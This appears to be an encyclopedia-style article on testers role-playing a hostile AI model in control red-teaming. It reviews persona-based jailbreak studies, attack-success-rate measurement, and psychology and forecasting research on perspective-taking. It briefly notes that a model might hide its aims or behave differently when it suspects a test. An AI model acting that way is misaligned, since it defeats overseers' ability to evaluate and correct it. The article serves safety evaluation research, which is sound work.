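# First-person role play of an AI model in control red-teaming

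## What it means to play the model

First-person role play of an AI model is a method of safety testing in which a person takes the place of the model, supposes that it wants to cause harm, and answers the question "I am the model, what do I do?" with actions. It is a form of red-teaming, which means testing a plan or system by having people act or think as its adversary. The alternative is outside analysis, in which the tester looks for weak points in the system without taking the adversary's part. Whether role players find attacks that outside analysts miss, or find better ones, is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what "playing the model" and "better" mean.

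When a company reports that it red-teamed its model, readers can't tell from that alone whether anyone played the model, because people use "red-teaming" both for imitating an adversary and for analysis that involves no role play. The UK Ministry of Defence, in its *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021), defines red teaming as the independent use of structured, creative and critical thinking techniques to help someone reach a better decision, which an analyst can do without pretending to be anybody. The ministry uses a separate term, red cell, for a team whose main job is to adopt an adversary's viewpoint, and notes that people often confuse the two. The Cyber Scheme (2026), a British body that examines security testers, describes red-teamers as mimicking an attacker and playing out the scenario that a real adversary would most likely use. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), by contrast, objects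 to treating the exercise as strictly adversarial.

### The model or its user

Most AI red-teamers play the part of a user, with the model as their target. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which people or other models send prompts to an AI system through its ordinary interface and try to draw out behaviour that its developer does not want. Some practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) similarly described their job as standing in for malicious actors.

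A control evaluation treats the AI model as the adversary and tests whether the safeguards around it would hold if it were trying to cause harm. ("Control" here means roughly what the Singapore International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety means by it in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026): monitoring a system after its makers have built it, and stepping in where needed.) The tester who plays the model tries to get past the safeguards, and no longer needs to talk the model into anything.

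Suppose a company refunds its staff's travel expenses. A malicious user is like a supplier who talks an honest employee into filing a false claim, while the model in this role play is like an employee who wants to pad his own claims. He already has a login, needs no persuading, and files claims every month, most of them honest. The accounts office has to catch the false ones. Training staff to resist pushy suppliers would not stop him. Similarly, a model's record of refusing bad requests from users is weak evidence about what the safeguards would catch if the model itself were the problem.

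### Four degrees of taking the role

Suppose Ruth, who runs the finance department, wants to know how an employee could pad his expense claims. If she uses outside analysis, she lays out the expenses policy from receipt to payment and asks at each step which check could fail. She may notice that nobody compares mileage claims with the office calendar. She doesn't have to imagine a particular employee.

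Role thinking, the lightest way of taking the role, means imagining alone how another party sees a situation, without acting it out. The term comes from Green and Armstrong's *Role Thinking* (2011), where it stands for the familiar advice to put yourself in the other person's shoes. Ruth asks herself how a travelling salesman would look at the claim form. It may occur to her that he thinks of the meal allowance as part of his pay. She then returns to her own role with a perspective that the policy document did not give her, but she has not had to make any choices as the salesman.

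She could also write a persona, a description of an adversary or user that gives motives, goals and skills. Hers is half a page on "Martin", who has worked in sales for nine years, was refused a raise in the spring, drives four hundred miles a week and is good with spreadsheets. Writing the persona down settles facts that role thinking leaves vague, and it lets someone else do the attacking. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) gave a language model "expert" personas, such as a political strategist, and everyday ones, such as a yoga instructor. The model rewrote test prompts to suit each character, so no person had to play the role. Outside analysts can also use a persona without playing it, as one more document about the system, so a written persona does not by itself show that anyone took the role.

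First-person role play begins when Ruth chooses actions as Martin, based on his goals, knowledge and abilities, and speaks as "I". She might say, "I am back from Leeds with four receipts, and one of them is for my sister's birthday lunch. Do I put it in?" She then has to continue from her answer: "If the lunch goes through, what do I claim next month? Was last month's total high enough that I should hold back?" Questions of timing and restraint come up without anyone listing them, whereas someone reading the policy step by step tends to treat each claim on its own. One drawback is that Ruth must set aside some of what she knows to play Martin properly. For example, she knows that the accounts office checks one claim in ten and he does not. An outside analyst can use everything Ruth knows, including that fact.

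In live play, someone answers Martin. A colleague plays the accounts clerk, queries the lunch and asks for the client's name, and Martin has to reply. Forecasting researchers use a strict version of this, which Kesten Green of Monash University calls simulated interaction. Several people play the parties to a conflict and respond to one another, and their decision serves as the forecast of what the real parties will do. A looser version is the tabletop exercise, a discussion-based simulation in which players take roles and a facilitator decides what follows. The military counterpart is the war game. The *Glossary of Common Red Teaming Terms* (2019) from CART, a red-teaming centre at the University at Albany, defines it as an activity in which events shape the players' decisions and those decisions shape events in turn. CART calls the people who run such an activity the white cell.

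Live play shows Ruth how the clerk responds, which outside analysis does not. She may learn that the clerk drops a query as soon as the salesman sounds annoyed. But this also makes live play hard to use as evidence about role-taking. If Ruth learns more from live play than from outside analysis, the reason may be the clerk's responses rather than the role she took. An analyst who had argued the policy through with the same clerk might have learned as much.

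### Different, stronger, realistic

Saying that role players find "better" attacks could mean that their attacks differ from those an outside analyst finds, that they are stronger, or that the real adversary would choose them. A method can do well by one of these standards and badly by the others.

Two methods of finding weaknesses can be compared by their coverage, the share of a system's real weaknesses that each finds, and by the overlap between their lists. Suppose the expenses system has twenty real weaknesses. Outside analysis finds twelve, and role play finds eight, three of which the analyst already had. Role play has lower coverage (40 per cent against 60), but together the two methods find seventeen. Outside analysis is the better choice for a company using only one method, but a company that has already done the analysis may still find five new weaknesses in an afternoon of role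 play. Calculating coverage requires knowing how many weaknesses there are in total. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022), an experiment on finding threats in software designs, has participants rate their own recall (coverage) and precision, the share of their listed threats that are correct. Self-rated precision might be useful, but to rate their recall, participants would need to know how many threats they missed.

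Strength usually means attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve their aim. This is probably the most misleading of the measures, although it looks like the easiest. Chouldechova and colleagues show that two such rates often cannot be compared, because the number of tries, the goals or the judge differ. In one published comparison, a method had a rate of 0.89 and its rival 0.31, but the researchers had taken the best of 392 responses to each request for the first method and only one response for the rival. An attack that works once in a hundred tries will work at least once in 392 tries about 98 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98). When Chouldechova and colleagues sent undisguised requests to an older model fifty times each, at least one response counted as a success for 83 per cent of the requests. The best of seventeen purpose-built methods had a reported rate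 of 88 per cent against the same model, though with a different judge.

The same thing would happen in the finance department. If each padded claim has a 5 per cent chance of slipping through, a role player who files fifty has a 92 per cent chance of at least one success, while an analyst who proposes one has a 5 per cent chance. That difference comes entirely from the number of attempts. The results also depend on the goal, and Martin, left to choose his own, may try to claim for a birthday lunch while the analyst tries to submit a forged hotel bill. The judge who decides what counts as success can also skew the comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two equally vulnerable systems, each with a true rate of 0.5. A judge who is right 80 per cent of the time on both still reports 0.60 for one and 0.46 for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each. A judge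 who found a vivid first-person story more convincing than a line in an analyst's table could favour role play in the same way.

No success rate measures whether the real adversary would attack that way, either. That is a question of realism, which is tested by comparing the players' choices with those of the party they played. *Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001) advises that players should be somewhat similar to the people they represent. Two errors threaten realism. Mirror imaging is assuming that an adversary thinks as you do. Egocentric bias is the related habit of judging another's mind by starting from your own and correcting too little. For example, Ruth, who has never lost a receipt, may play Martin as a careful schemer when the real Martin rounds up his mileage in the car park and forgets about it.

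How much realism matters depends on what the result is for. If Ruth means to close every gap, closing one that Martin would never have thought of does no harm. If she can close only three, she needs to know which ones he would use. A control evaluation falls between these two cases. Evaluators assume that the model is trying to attack, so an attack counts even if the model would be more likely to choose another. But the model must be able to carry it out, and a human player can overestimate or underestimate what the model can do.

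The *PersonaTeaming* results show the measures coming apart in practice. Deng and colleagues started from up to 150 harmful requests in a public test set, had a language model rewrite them with and without personas, and sent the results to six target models. They recorded the attack success rate and a score for variety, which is higher when the prompts repeat fewer of one another's words. These are the averages over the six models for five of their nine conditions:

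| Persona given to the rewriting model | Attack success rate | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.153 | 0.592 |
| One fixed expert (a "historical revisionist") | 0.257 | 0.580 |
| Experts generated to suit each request | 0.223 | 0.632 |
| One fixed everyday user (a yoga instructor) | 0.133 | 0.633 |
| Everyday users generated to suit each request | 0.160 | 0.670 |

The persona with the highest success rate produced slightly less variety than no persona. The generated everyday users produced the most variety but hardly raised the success rate. The generated experts improved both, so success and variety don't always trade off, but the persona that scored best on one measure was the wrong choice for the other. Variety of wording is also a poor substitute for coverage, because two prompts with no words in common can exploit the same weakness.

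Deng and colleagues suggest that stated motives drive success, while details of daily life drive variety. If so, that would favour role play, which starts from the adversary's goals. However, their expert personas combined motives, skills and a profession, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of each. Their only evidence on realism was remarks from practitioners who tried the tool. One said that most of the generated prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group. Another found some of them useful for attacks although they were "not necessarily things I would do or say".

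### The missing trial

No published study appears to have randomly assigned testers either to play an AI model or to analyse the same system from outside. The closest is the second half of *PersonaTeaming*, in which eleven industry practitioners attacked a model by hand for about ten minutes, with a menu of attack styles for another ten, and then with personas they wrote themselves for thirty. Some wrote personas in the first person and some in the third. Those who used the first person were more reluctant to push towards harmful content, and one said, "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back."

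That is a warning for anyone who expects the first person to make testers bolder, but the study didn't test first-person role play. The "I" in those personas was mostly the practitioner, with their own hobbies and home town, while the third-person personas were characters such as a spy who spoke three languages. A tester who says "I" as Martin is speaking as somebody else, and may not hold back in the same way. Nobody assigned the practitioners to first or third person, everyone went through the sessions in the same order, and all of them played users rather than models. The practitioners who wrote more personas also had fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.68), but there were only eleven of them, and writing personas may simply have left less time for attacks. Deng and colleagues call for a controlled experiment with a larger sample.

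Until someone runs a randomized comparison of playing the model with analyzing it from outside, the case for or against playing the model has to rest on indirect evidence. Psychologists have tested whether taking another person's perspective makes judgements more accurate, as most people expect. Forecasting researchers have compared imagining a role with acting it out, checking the predictions from each against real decisions. Security researchers have counted what different search methods find. The adversaries in this work are people, so the results apply to a model only to the extent that it resembles them. In some exercises people did play an AI, but there was no randomly assigned group of outside analysts for comparison.

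## Psychological theory and laboratory experiments

Psychologists have two main accounts of how people work out what someone else is thinking. According to simulation theory, people use their own minds as a model of the other person's. They imagine being in the other's situation, notice what they would think and want there, and assume that the other thinks and wants the same. The rival account, called "theory-theory", holds that people apply general knowledge about how minds work, much as a mechanic uses general knowledge about engines to diagnose a car.

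Ruth can use either simulation or theory when she wonders whether Martin will claim for his sister's birthday lunch. If she simulates, she imagines that she has been refused a raise and is sitting at the kitchen table with four receipts, and she begins to see the lunch as something the company owes her. If she uses theory, she recalls that people who feel underpaid sometimes find ways to make up the difference. First-person role play relies mainly on simulation and outside analysis mainly on theory, but each uses some of the other. An analyst who asks what a dishonest employee would do relies on some picture of dishonest employees, and a role player who is nothing like the character has to fill the gaps with general knowledge.

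The two accounts make different predictions about someone who plays an AI model. Simulation works only to the extent that both minds would have the same thoughts in the same situation. Ruth and Martin both get tired, dread being caught and remember last month's claim. Testers can give a player the model's instructions, its tools and the messages it would receive, but the player still interprets them with a human mind, which gets bored and fears embarrassment. If the model would respond differently, the player may never notice, because a wrong answer feels as natural as a right one. This can happen even between people. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) gives the example of a sighted person who walks around a room blindfolded to find out what lifelong blindness is like.

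The difference in kind matters less when the problem determines the answer, because a player with quite a different mind can still find it. If an accounts office never checks claims under twenty pounds, anyone who wants to cheat it has a reason to stay under that amount, whether that is Martin, Ruth or a piece of software. Simulation is much less reliable when the answer depends on temperament, habit or ability. Language models learn from human writing, which is some reason to expect an overlap there too, but a system can learn to write like people without making decisions the way they do.

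When people use a theory of a mind to predict what it will do, their accuracy depends on how much they know about that mind, even if it differs in kind from their own. An engineer who has read thousands of a model's transcripts has a better theory of that model than someone who knows AI only from films. On this account, saying "I" adds no knowledge, so role play should help only if it prompts people to use knowledge they would otherwise not use.

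### Starting from one's own view

Adults probably use both simulation and theory. Epley, Keysar and colleagues propose in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (2004) that people start from their own view of a situation, which resembles simulation, and then correct it with what they believe about the other person, which takes some theory. Suppose a man hears a hidden message in a song after a friend has told him what to listen for, and he has to guess how many people would hear it without the hint. He begins near "everyone", sees that this is too high, and lowers his guess in steps until it seems plausible. Because he stops at the first plausible figure, his guess tends to stay close to his own experience, and the result is usually egocentric bias.

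Because the correction takes time, hurrying people should make them more egocentric. Epley and colleagues tested this with 96 students, who read short stories about a man called Tom and then heard messages he had left on an answering machine. In one message, Tom tells a friend that the friend has to see a comedian himself "to believe how hilarious he really is". Some students had read that Tom loved the show and others that he hated it. The students had to say whether the friend, who didn't know Tom's opinion, would hear the message as sarcastic. Students who took their time expected the friend to hear sarcasm in 50 per cent of the messages when Tom had disliked something and 45 per cent when he had liked it, a gap that could easily be chance. Students who had three seconds to answer expected it in 66 and 28 per cent, because they treated their own knowledge as if the friend shared it.

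Rewarding people for accuracy had the opposite effect. In another experiment, 61 students tasted Coke and Pepsi, knowing which was which, and estimated how many people could tell them apart without being told. Half of the tasters in an earlier test had identified them correctly. Students offered no reward guessed 65 per cent on average, while those who could win a $50 gift certificate for the best estimate guessed 54 per cent.

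The last experiment in the series concerned why people stop too soon. Some students gave a single estimate of how many readers would take one of Tom's messages as sincere, and others gave the lowest and highest figures they found plausible. When Tom had disliked the event, the plausible range ran from 59 to 73 per cent and the average single estimate was 61. When he had liked it, the range ran from 64 to 78 and the average single estimate was 78. In both cases people had stopped at or near the end of the range closest to what they knew. They would have been more accurate if they had gone a little further.

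Someone who plays an AI model for an afternoon is exposed to the same problem. The first plan that seems like something a model might do is likely to be close to what the player would do. Longer sessions and a reward for realism might help, but extra time is not much use to a player who can't tell which way to adjust. The students knew which piece of information Tom's listeners and the cola drinkers lacked, so they knew which way to correct. A player often doesn't know whether a model would be more or less patient than a person, or more or less cautious.

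People may not start from themselves when the other side seems very different. Epley and colleagues suggest that a logger judging an environmentalist will draw on a stored picture of what environmentalists are like, and they cite research in which partisans overestimated how far apart the two sides were. A player could make either mistake with an AI model. If the model writes fluent, friendly English, the player may treat it as a person much like himself, which intelligence analysts would call mirror imaging. If he thinks of the model as alien, he may instead play the cold machine of science fiction.

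### Twenty-five tests of accuracy

Anchoring and adjustment explains why people misread others, but not whether deliberately taking another person's perspective makes them more accurate. Most people think it does. Eyal and colleagues asked 336 online workers to predict the results of experiments in which one group took a test of understanding others and another took it while imagining themselves in the other person's place. About 68 per cent expected the second group to do better. The rest split evenly between expecting it to do worse and no difference.

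Eyal and colleagues then ran 25 experiments. In the first 15, participants judged strangers from pictures or short videos. They named the emotion in a face or a posture, picked a word for the expression in a pair of eyes, separated real smiles from fake ones, or decided who was lying. One group's instructions included "putting yourself into the other person's shoes as if you were that person", while a control group got no such advice. The perspective-taking group scored slightly lower, by 0.26 standard deviations. Only a few of the separate comparisons were statistically significant, and one of those favoured perspective-taking, so the safest conclusion is that the instruction did not help. Participants who received it did report trying harder to see things from the other person's side, and they took longer to answer.

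A photograph of a stranger's eyes reveals little about that person's perspective, so this was arguably an unfair test. In the next nine experiments, participants knew more about the person whose views they were predicting. Some predicted which activities or opinions their own romantic partners would endorse. Others chatted with a stranger first and then predicted the stranger's taste in films, jokes, videos or art. Perspective-taking again failed to improve accuracy. The perspective-takers did slightly worse than the control group on one measure and did not differ reliably from it on two others.

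One of the nine came fairly close to role play. Business students played either a manager hoping for promotion or the partner in the firm appraising him. They held a twenty-minute meeting in character and then guessed what the other was thinking. Eyal and colleagues told some of them to see the meeting through the other character's eyes, but those students guessed no better. On one of the questions about the manager's chance of promotion, they were wrong by 28 percentage points on average, against 21 for the others, a difference that narrowly missed significance. Because everyone in the experiment was playing a part, it can't show whether playing a part helps. It does suggest that telling role-players to think as the other person won't by itself make them better judges of each other.

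Over all 25 experiments, perspective-taking lowered accuracy by 0.23 of a standard deviation, with a margin of error from 0.13 to 0.32. This is a small effect, which would put the typical perspective-taker at about the 41st percentile of the control group. Perspective-taking had mixed effects on confidence. Perspective-takers thought they had got fewer answers right in the tests with pictures and videos, but when they knew the other person, they tended, if anything, to become more confident.

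### Less bias without more accuracy

The instruction did change how people thought. In four of the experiments, participants also read about a girl called Vicki who puts her violin in a blue box and goes out. Her sister then moves it to a red box and rearranges the room. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look in the red box first. They knew the violin was there and Vicki did not, so a high estimate was a sign of egocentric bias. Perspective-taking reduced this bias, and in one experiment the average estimate fell from 39 to 28 per cent.

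The experimenters built the test so that the participant's own knowledge always pointed to the wrong box, so relying on it less could only help. The perspective-takers could therefore have done better without understanding Vicki any better. Eyal and colleagues compare this to guessing the tosses of a two-headed coin, where anyone who stops favoring tails will guess better without having learned to predict coins.

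Outside the laboratory, a person's own view is often a good guide to someone else's. Suppose Ruth strongly agrees that the police should be stricter, a 6 on a seven-point scale, and has to guess her husband's answer. She first guesses 6, then takes his perspective and changes her guess to 4. Her error shrinks from three points to one if his real answer is 3, but grows from zero to two if it is 6. Her egocentric bias falls by the same amount in both cases. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment in which married people would have predicted each other's answers more accurately by giving their own opinions.

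The same reasoning applies to stereotypes, which perspective-taking also tends to weaken. Eyal and colleagues remark that someone facing a tiger gains nothing by setting aside his beliefs about tigers. A tester who has read many transcripts from a model holds some accurate generalisations about it, and would be unwise to drop them to play one vividly imagined character. A role player who reports that she stopped thinking like herself may be right, but she may still be no closer to thinking like the model.

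### Getting a perspective by asking

Only asking the other person raised accuracy. In the last of the 25 experiments, 104 people predicted their partners' answers to twenty opinion statements. The couples had been together for ten years on average. Some predictors used any strategy they liked. Others spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. A third group spent five minutes asking their partners about some or all of the statements. Eyal and colleagues call asking "getting" a perspective, as opposed to taking one.

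| What the predictor did first | Average error (seven-point scale) | Exactly right, out of 20 | Believed they had exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 1.15 | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 1.21 | 6.4 | 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

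People who spent five minutes imagining their partner's day made large errors. They would have done about as well by writing down their own opinions, since the partners' opinions in the group free to use any strategy differed by 1.77 points on average. Asking the partner nearly halved the error, but it helped only with the statements the couple had discussed. The survey was designed to keep its statements unrelated to one another, though. If a person's opinions are more closely related, hearing one should help the listener predict others.

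Participants whose partners had told them every answer were about as confident as those who had imagined the answers, and everyone thought they had done far better than they had. A red team therefore can't use its players' confidence to check whether they have understood how the model thinks.

The finding that asking people what they think reveals what they think matters for AI because testers can question a model in ways they could never question a foreign general or a thief. They can put the model in the same situation a thousand times and read what it does. A model that is hiding its aims may not answer honestly, and people's reports about themselves also fail when they have a reason to lie or don't know what they think. Watching what the model does is less vulnerable to this problem than asking what it would do, though a model might behave differently if it suspected a test.

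Putting the judge in the other person's actual situation is a method between asking and imagining. Eyal and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhou and colleagues (2017) in which people guessed how someone had reacted to a series of emotional pictures. Some watched a video of the person's face, and others saw the pictures. Those who saw the pictures were much more accurate, although people tended to overrate how well they could read faces. This favours role play in which the tester works with the model's real instructions, tools and incoming messages, because these provide information that merely imagining being the model does not. But the people in that experiment reacted to the pictures much as other people had, and the benefit would shrink wherever a model reacts differently from the tester.

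### Negotiation and competition

A red team is interested in opponents, but none of this work was about them. The evidence for perspective-taking looks better in research on opponents. *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues, 2008) compared perspective-taking with empathy in negotiations between business students. Perspective-taking meant working out what the other side thinks and wants, and empathy meant connecting with what it feels.

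In the first experiment, 35 pairs negotiated the sale of a petrol station. The buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum, so no deal on price alone was possible. However, the seller wanted to go on a long sailing trip and would need a job afterwards, and the buyer needed managers, so a lower price with a promise of work would suit them both. Twenty-four pairs found such a deal. Pairs whose members described themselves as habitual perspective-takers were more likely to find one, but self-described empathy did not help.

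In the second experiment, Galinsky and colleagues gave 76 buyers different instructions for the same negotiation. Some were told to concentrate on their own role, some to understand what the seller was feeling, and some to understand the seller's thoughts, interests and purposes. A third experiment used similar instructions for a recruiter negotiating eight terms of employment with a job candidate. The two sides valued the terms differently. The bonus, for example, was worth up to 4,000 points to the candidate and 1,600 to the recruiter, while holiday time was the reverse, so both could gain if the candidate accepted less holiday time in exchange for a larger bonus.

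| Instruction | Petrol station deals reached | Job negotiation: points for the pair (maximum 13,200) | Job negotiation: recruiter's own points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on own role | 39% | 10,961 | 5,515 |
| Empathy | 54% | 11,711 | 5,092 |
| Perspective-taking | 76% | 12,150 | 6,220 |

Perspective-takers did better on all three measures than people who had focused on their own role. They also did better than the empathisers, but the differences in deals reached and joint points could both have been due to chance. Empathy had one clear advantage in the petrol station negotiation, where sellers were happiest with how they had been treated when the buyer was empathetic. In the job negotiation, empathy put recruiters at a disadvantage, because they increased the joint total somewhat but most of the increase went to the candidates.

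Whether perspective-taking or empathy works better seems to depend on the task. Gilin and colleagues (2013) later found that perspective-taking did better in a war game that depended on understanding an opponent's strategic intentions, while empathy did better in a coalition-forming game where players had to spot who was close to whom. Playing an AI model that is trying to get past safeguards looks more like the war game, so if either skill helps, it is probably perspective-taking. Gilin told Scientific American that people can train both.

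Perspective-taking can also have drawbacks in competition. In a series of competitive negotiations by Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006), people who adopted their opponent's perspective overestimated how selfish the opponent would be. In the resulting pattern, called reactive egoism, people who consider the other side's view become less self-serving in their judgements of what is fair but then behave more selfishly. One natural explanation is that they expect the other side to act selfishly and want to act first. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Dark Side of Empathy* reports that experiments by Jason Pierce and colleagues (2013) supported their hypothesis that perspective-taking in competition draws attention to conflicting interests and to the threat a rival poses. Competitors who took their rival's perspective could end up behaving unethically.

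Becoming suspicious and unscrupulous is a liability for a negotiator, but it may be partly an advantage for a red team, which is supposed to think of unscrupulous things to do. The overestimate of selfishness is more of a problem, because it is an error about the opponent.

### Better results without better judgement

Perspective-taking made negotiators more successful, but across 25 experiments it did not make people more accurate at judging others. These findings are compatible because Galinsky and colleagues measured how the negotiations turned out and did not test what the buyers believed about the sellers. A negotiator can do well with a false belief. For example, a buyer might wrongly decide that the owner of the petrol station is lonely and offer him a job so that he has company. The owner might accept because he will be out of money after his trip. Another buyer might know exactly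 what the owner will accept and still fail to reach a deal because she cannot pay that much.

Perspective-taking could improve a result in several ways without improving judgement. Eyal and colleagues suggest that it may make people more willing to cooperate, or more inclined to act on what they already know about the other side. In the petrol station negotiation, the buyer could also question the seller. Galinsky and colleagues point out that the deal depends on the buyer drawing out the seller's plans and seeing their value, and a buyer who has just been told to consider the seller's interests has good reason to ask about them. If perspective-taking helped because it led buyers to ask, a role player who works alone would miss most of the benefit.

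Gilin and colleagues tried to measure accuracy in the fourth of their studies. Perspective-takers were better than empathisers at telling generous partners from selfish ones when the partners' appeals were about thoughts rather than feelings. Eyal and colleagues object that the partners were hypothetical, so answers could only be checked against the researchers' own assessment of the appeals, not any real person's behaviour. The result is therefore weak evidence that perspective-taking directs attention to useful cues.

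More recent experiments suggest that success in negotiation doesn't reliably follow either. Cantiani, van Beest and Erle (2025), in *Measured but Not Induced Perspective-taking Predicts Success in Coalition Formation*, had 1,446 people play a game in groups of three. Each player ran a transport company with 4, 3 or 2 tons of goods. Companies with a combined total of at least 5 tons could share a truck and split a bonus of 9,000 euros. The company with 4 tons is at a disadvantage because the two smaller ones can reach 5 tons without it and expect it to ask for too much. Before the game, Cantiani and colleagues told some of the players with 4 tons to consider the others' perspectives and the rest to focus on their own.

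The advice changed these players' opening proposals. In the first of two experiments, 48 per cent of the perspective-takers began by proposing a deal that included all three companies, against 28 per cent of the self-focused players. They also asked for about 400 euros less for themselves. Perspective-takers got into the winning coalition 41 per cent of the time and won 1,760 euros on average, against 49 per cent and 2,192 euros for self-focused players. Neither difference was significant. The researchers had given the other two players neutral tips, which may have made them greedier, so they ran the experiment again without the tips. This time the results were almost equal. Perspective-takers got into the winning coalition 54 per cent of the time and won 2,481 euros on average, against 53 per cent and 2,377 euros for self-focused players.

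In the second experiment, the perspective-takers were also better at estimating which coalitions the players as a whole would form. However, they gave their estimates after the game, and what they had seen while playing probably affected their answers. If the gain was real, perspective-taking improved their judgement but not their results, the reverse of the petrol station experiment. Cantiani and colleagues found no sign of reactive egoism, possibly because the perspective-takers saw the game as cooperative.

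An earlier study with the same game found that players who reported more perspective-taking during play did win more, but perspective-taking may not have been the cause. People who think about others unprompted may simply be better negotiators, or players who were doing well may have had more reason to think about the others. Similarly, if the best testers on a company's red team say that they imagine themselves as the model, telling the other testers to do so may not make them as good.

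### From judging people to finding attacks

Participants in these experiments judged other people's emotions and opinions, or bargained with them. They were not looking for weaknesses in a system, so the experiments don't measure coverage or attack success rate. The accuracy experiments are the most relevant to realism, and their results are discouraging. A tester who is told to think like the model but given no new information will probably not predict it any better.

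Finding an attack is a different task, because the attacker can try the idea on the system. If Ruth, playing Martin, decides to split one large dinner into three small claims, she can submit them and see whether the office notices. Even if she is entirely wrong about what Martin would do, she may still have found a hole in the expenses policy. For that purpose, role play needs to produce ideas that the outside analyst didn't have, and some false beliefs about the adversary might make those ideas more varied.

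The comparison groups also differ. Everyone in the 25 experiments had to judge what another person thought or felt, so even the control groups, who had no special instructions, were already considering another mind. Outside analysts working through a policy line by line may not be considering any mind. Eyal and colleagues allow that perspective-taking could help in such a case. A politician who takes the citizens' perspective before proposing a law might remember something she already knows about their views, even if her beliefs about them become no more accurate. The theory account allows for this benefit, which is the best argument in this literature for having testers play the model. However, it is untested here, because nobody compared people prompted to think about an adversary with people studying a system.

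Most of the instructions amounted to role thinking, which has a poor record in forecasting too, and participants seldom had to choose actions as the person they imagined. *Perspective-Taking and Reactions Toward Poor Performers in Groups* points out that researchers have also tended to record how hard people try to take a perspective, not what they conclude from it. A red team could easily make the same mistake by rewarding players for staying in character rather than for finding new attacks.

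The findings about competition suggest that players tend to exaggerate an opponent's selfishness. If so, this does little harm in a control evaluation, which assumes a hostile model anyway. It could do more harm when a team has to choose which gaps to close first, because imagining the worst is poor preparation for ranking them.

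## Forecasting experiments: imagining a role and acting it out

The evidence that role thinking forecasts poorly comes mainly from an experiment by Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, reported in *Role Thinking*. They asked people to predict the outcomes of nine real conflicts by thinking about how the parties would see the situation. Twenty-seven naval postgraduate students, treated as the experts, made 101 forecasts, and 103 second-year organisational behaviour students made 107.

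The experts were right 31 per cent of the time and the novices 33 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for choosing at random from the possible decisions. When groups of novices acted out the opposing sides with one another, their decisions matched the real ones 60 per cent of the time. Each role-thinking group made about a hundred forecasts, so the margin of error is at least nine points either way. Imagining the other side may therefore help a little, but it is very unlikely to help as much as acting did.

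### A supermarket and an appliance maker

*Predicting the Outcome of Marketing Negotiations* (Armstrong and Hutcherson, 1989) describes one of the cases that Armstrong and Green used over the years. In 1961, the manufacturer Philco wanted supermarkets to start selling major appliances, which was a new and untested idea. A shopper paying for an appliance in instalments would hand in her till receipts and get 5.5 per cent of the total off her monthly payment, so $100 of groceries would save her $5.50. Philco and the supermarket would share the cost. Participants had to predict whether the supermarket would adopt the plan for the long term, try it as a short promotion, or reject it.

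Some business students read the description in pairs, discussed it and gave their opinion by picking one of the three outcomes. Others played the negotiators, two for Philco and two for the supermarket. Each pair had ten to twenty minutes to prepare its strategy out of the other's hearing, and then the four met at a table that represented the supermarket's headquarters. Under the 1989 version of the instructions, players had to act as they themselves would in that role, improvise realistically and stay in the role throughout. They negotiated until they agreed or ran out of time. Then they separated and wrote down the decision or, if there was none, what they thought it would have been.

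The supermarket accepted the long-term plan in nine of the twelve role plays, as the real supermarket had done. Only one of the 37 opinions predicted this. Armstrong says the deal turned out badly for both companies, and he suspects that experts are better at working out what should happen than what will. Game theorists who later read the case mostly expected a short trial, which sounds more prudent.

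### Students against game theorists

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared students with 21 game theorists, who use mathematics to study choices whose results depend on what others choose. Across six cases, including the supermarket, the game theorists were right 37 per cent of the time, students using their own judgement 28 per cent, and students playing roles 64 per cent. In one case, a nurses' pay dispute, each group had two students playing the management, two the union and one a mediator. The mediator waited elsewhere until the parties called for one or half an hour had passed, because the law at the time provided for a mediator if talks failed. Eighteen of the 22 groups arrived at the real settlement.

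Most of the game theorists' advantage over unaided students came from one case, in which a drug company's board had to decide whether to withdraw the drug Panalba. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, excluded this case because the company's opponents took no part. Without it, the game theorists' forecasts averaged 28 per cent accuracy, compared with 27 per cent for unaided students and 61 per cent for role players. When he then dropped each of the other five cases in turn, the role players' average stayed between 56 and 69 per cent.

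Commentators on the 2002 study suggested that game theorists might do better with other types of conflict. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, therefore added three cases of types that game theorists had themselves tried to predict: an employee's grievance about her pay grade, a telecoms takeover, and a dispute between Iraq and Syria over the water of the Euphrates. He disguised the names and threw out the answers of anyone who recognised a case. These are the percentages of correct forecasts, with some earlier answers recoded:

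| Conflict | Chance | Students' own judgement | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Supermarket plan | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telecoms takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel plant investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Euphrates water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
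| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Simulated interaction did better than the game theorists in all eight cases. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen by chance about once in 256 tries. The most common result of the role plays was the right one in seven of the eight cases, compared with three for the game theorists. Green asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts how accurate they expected each method to be, and they typically answered 50 per cent for game theorists and 40 per cent for simulated interaction.

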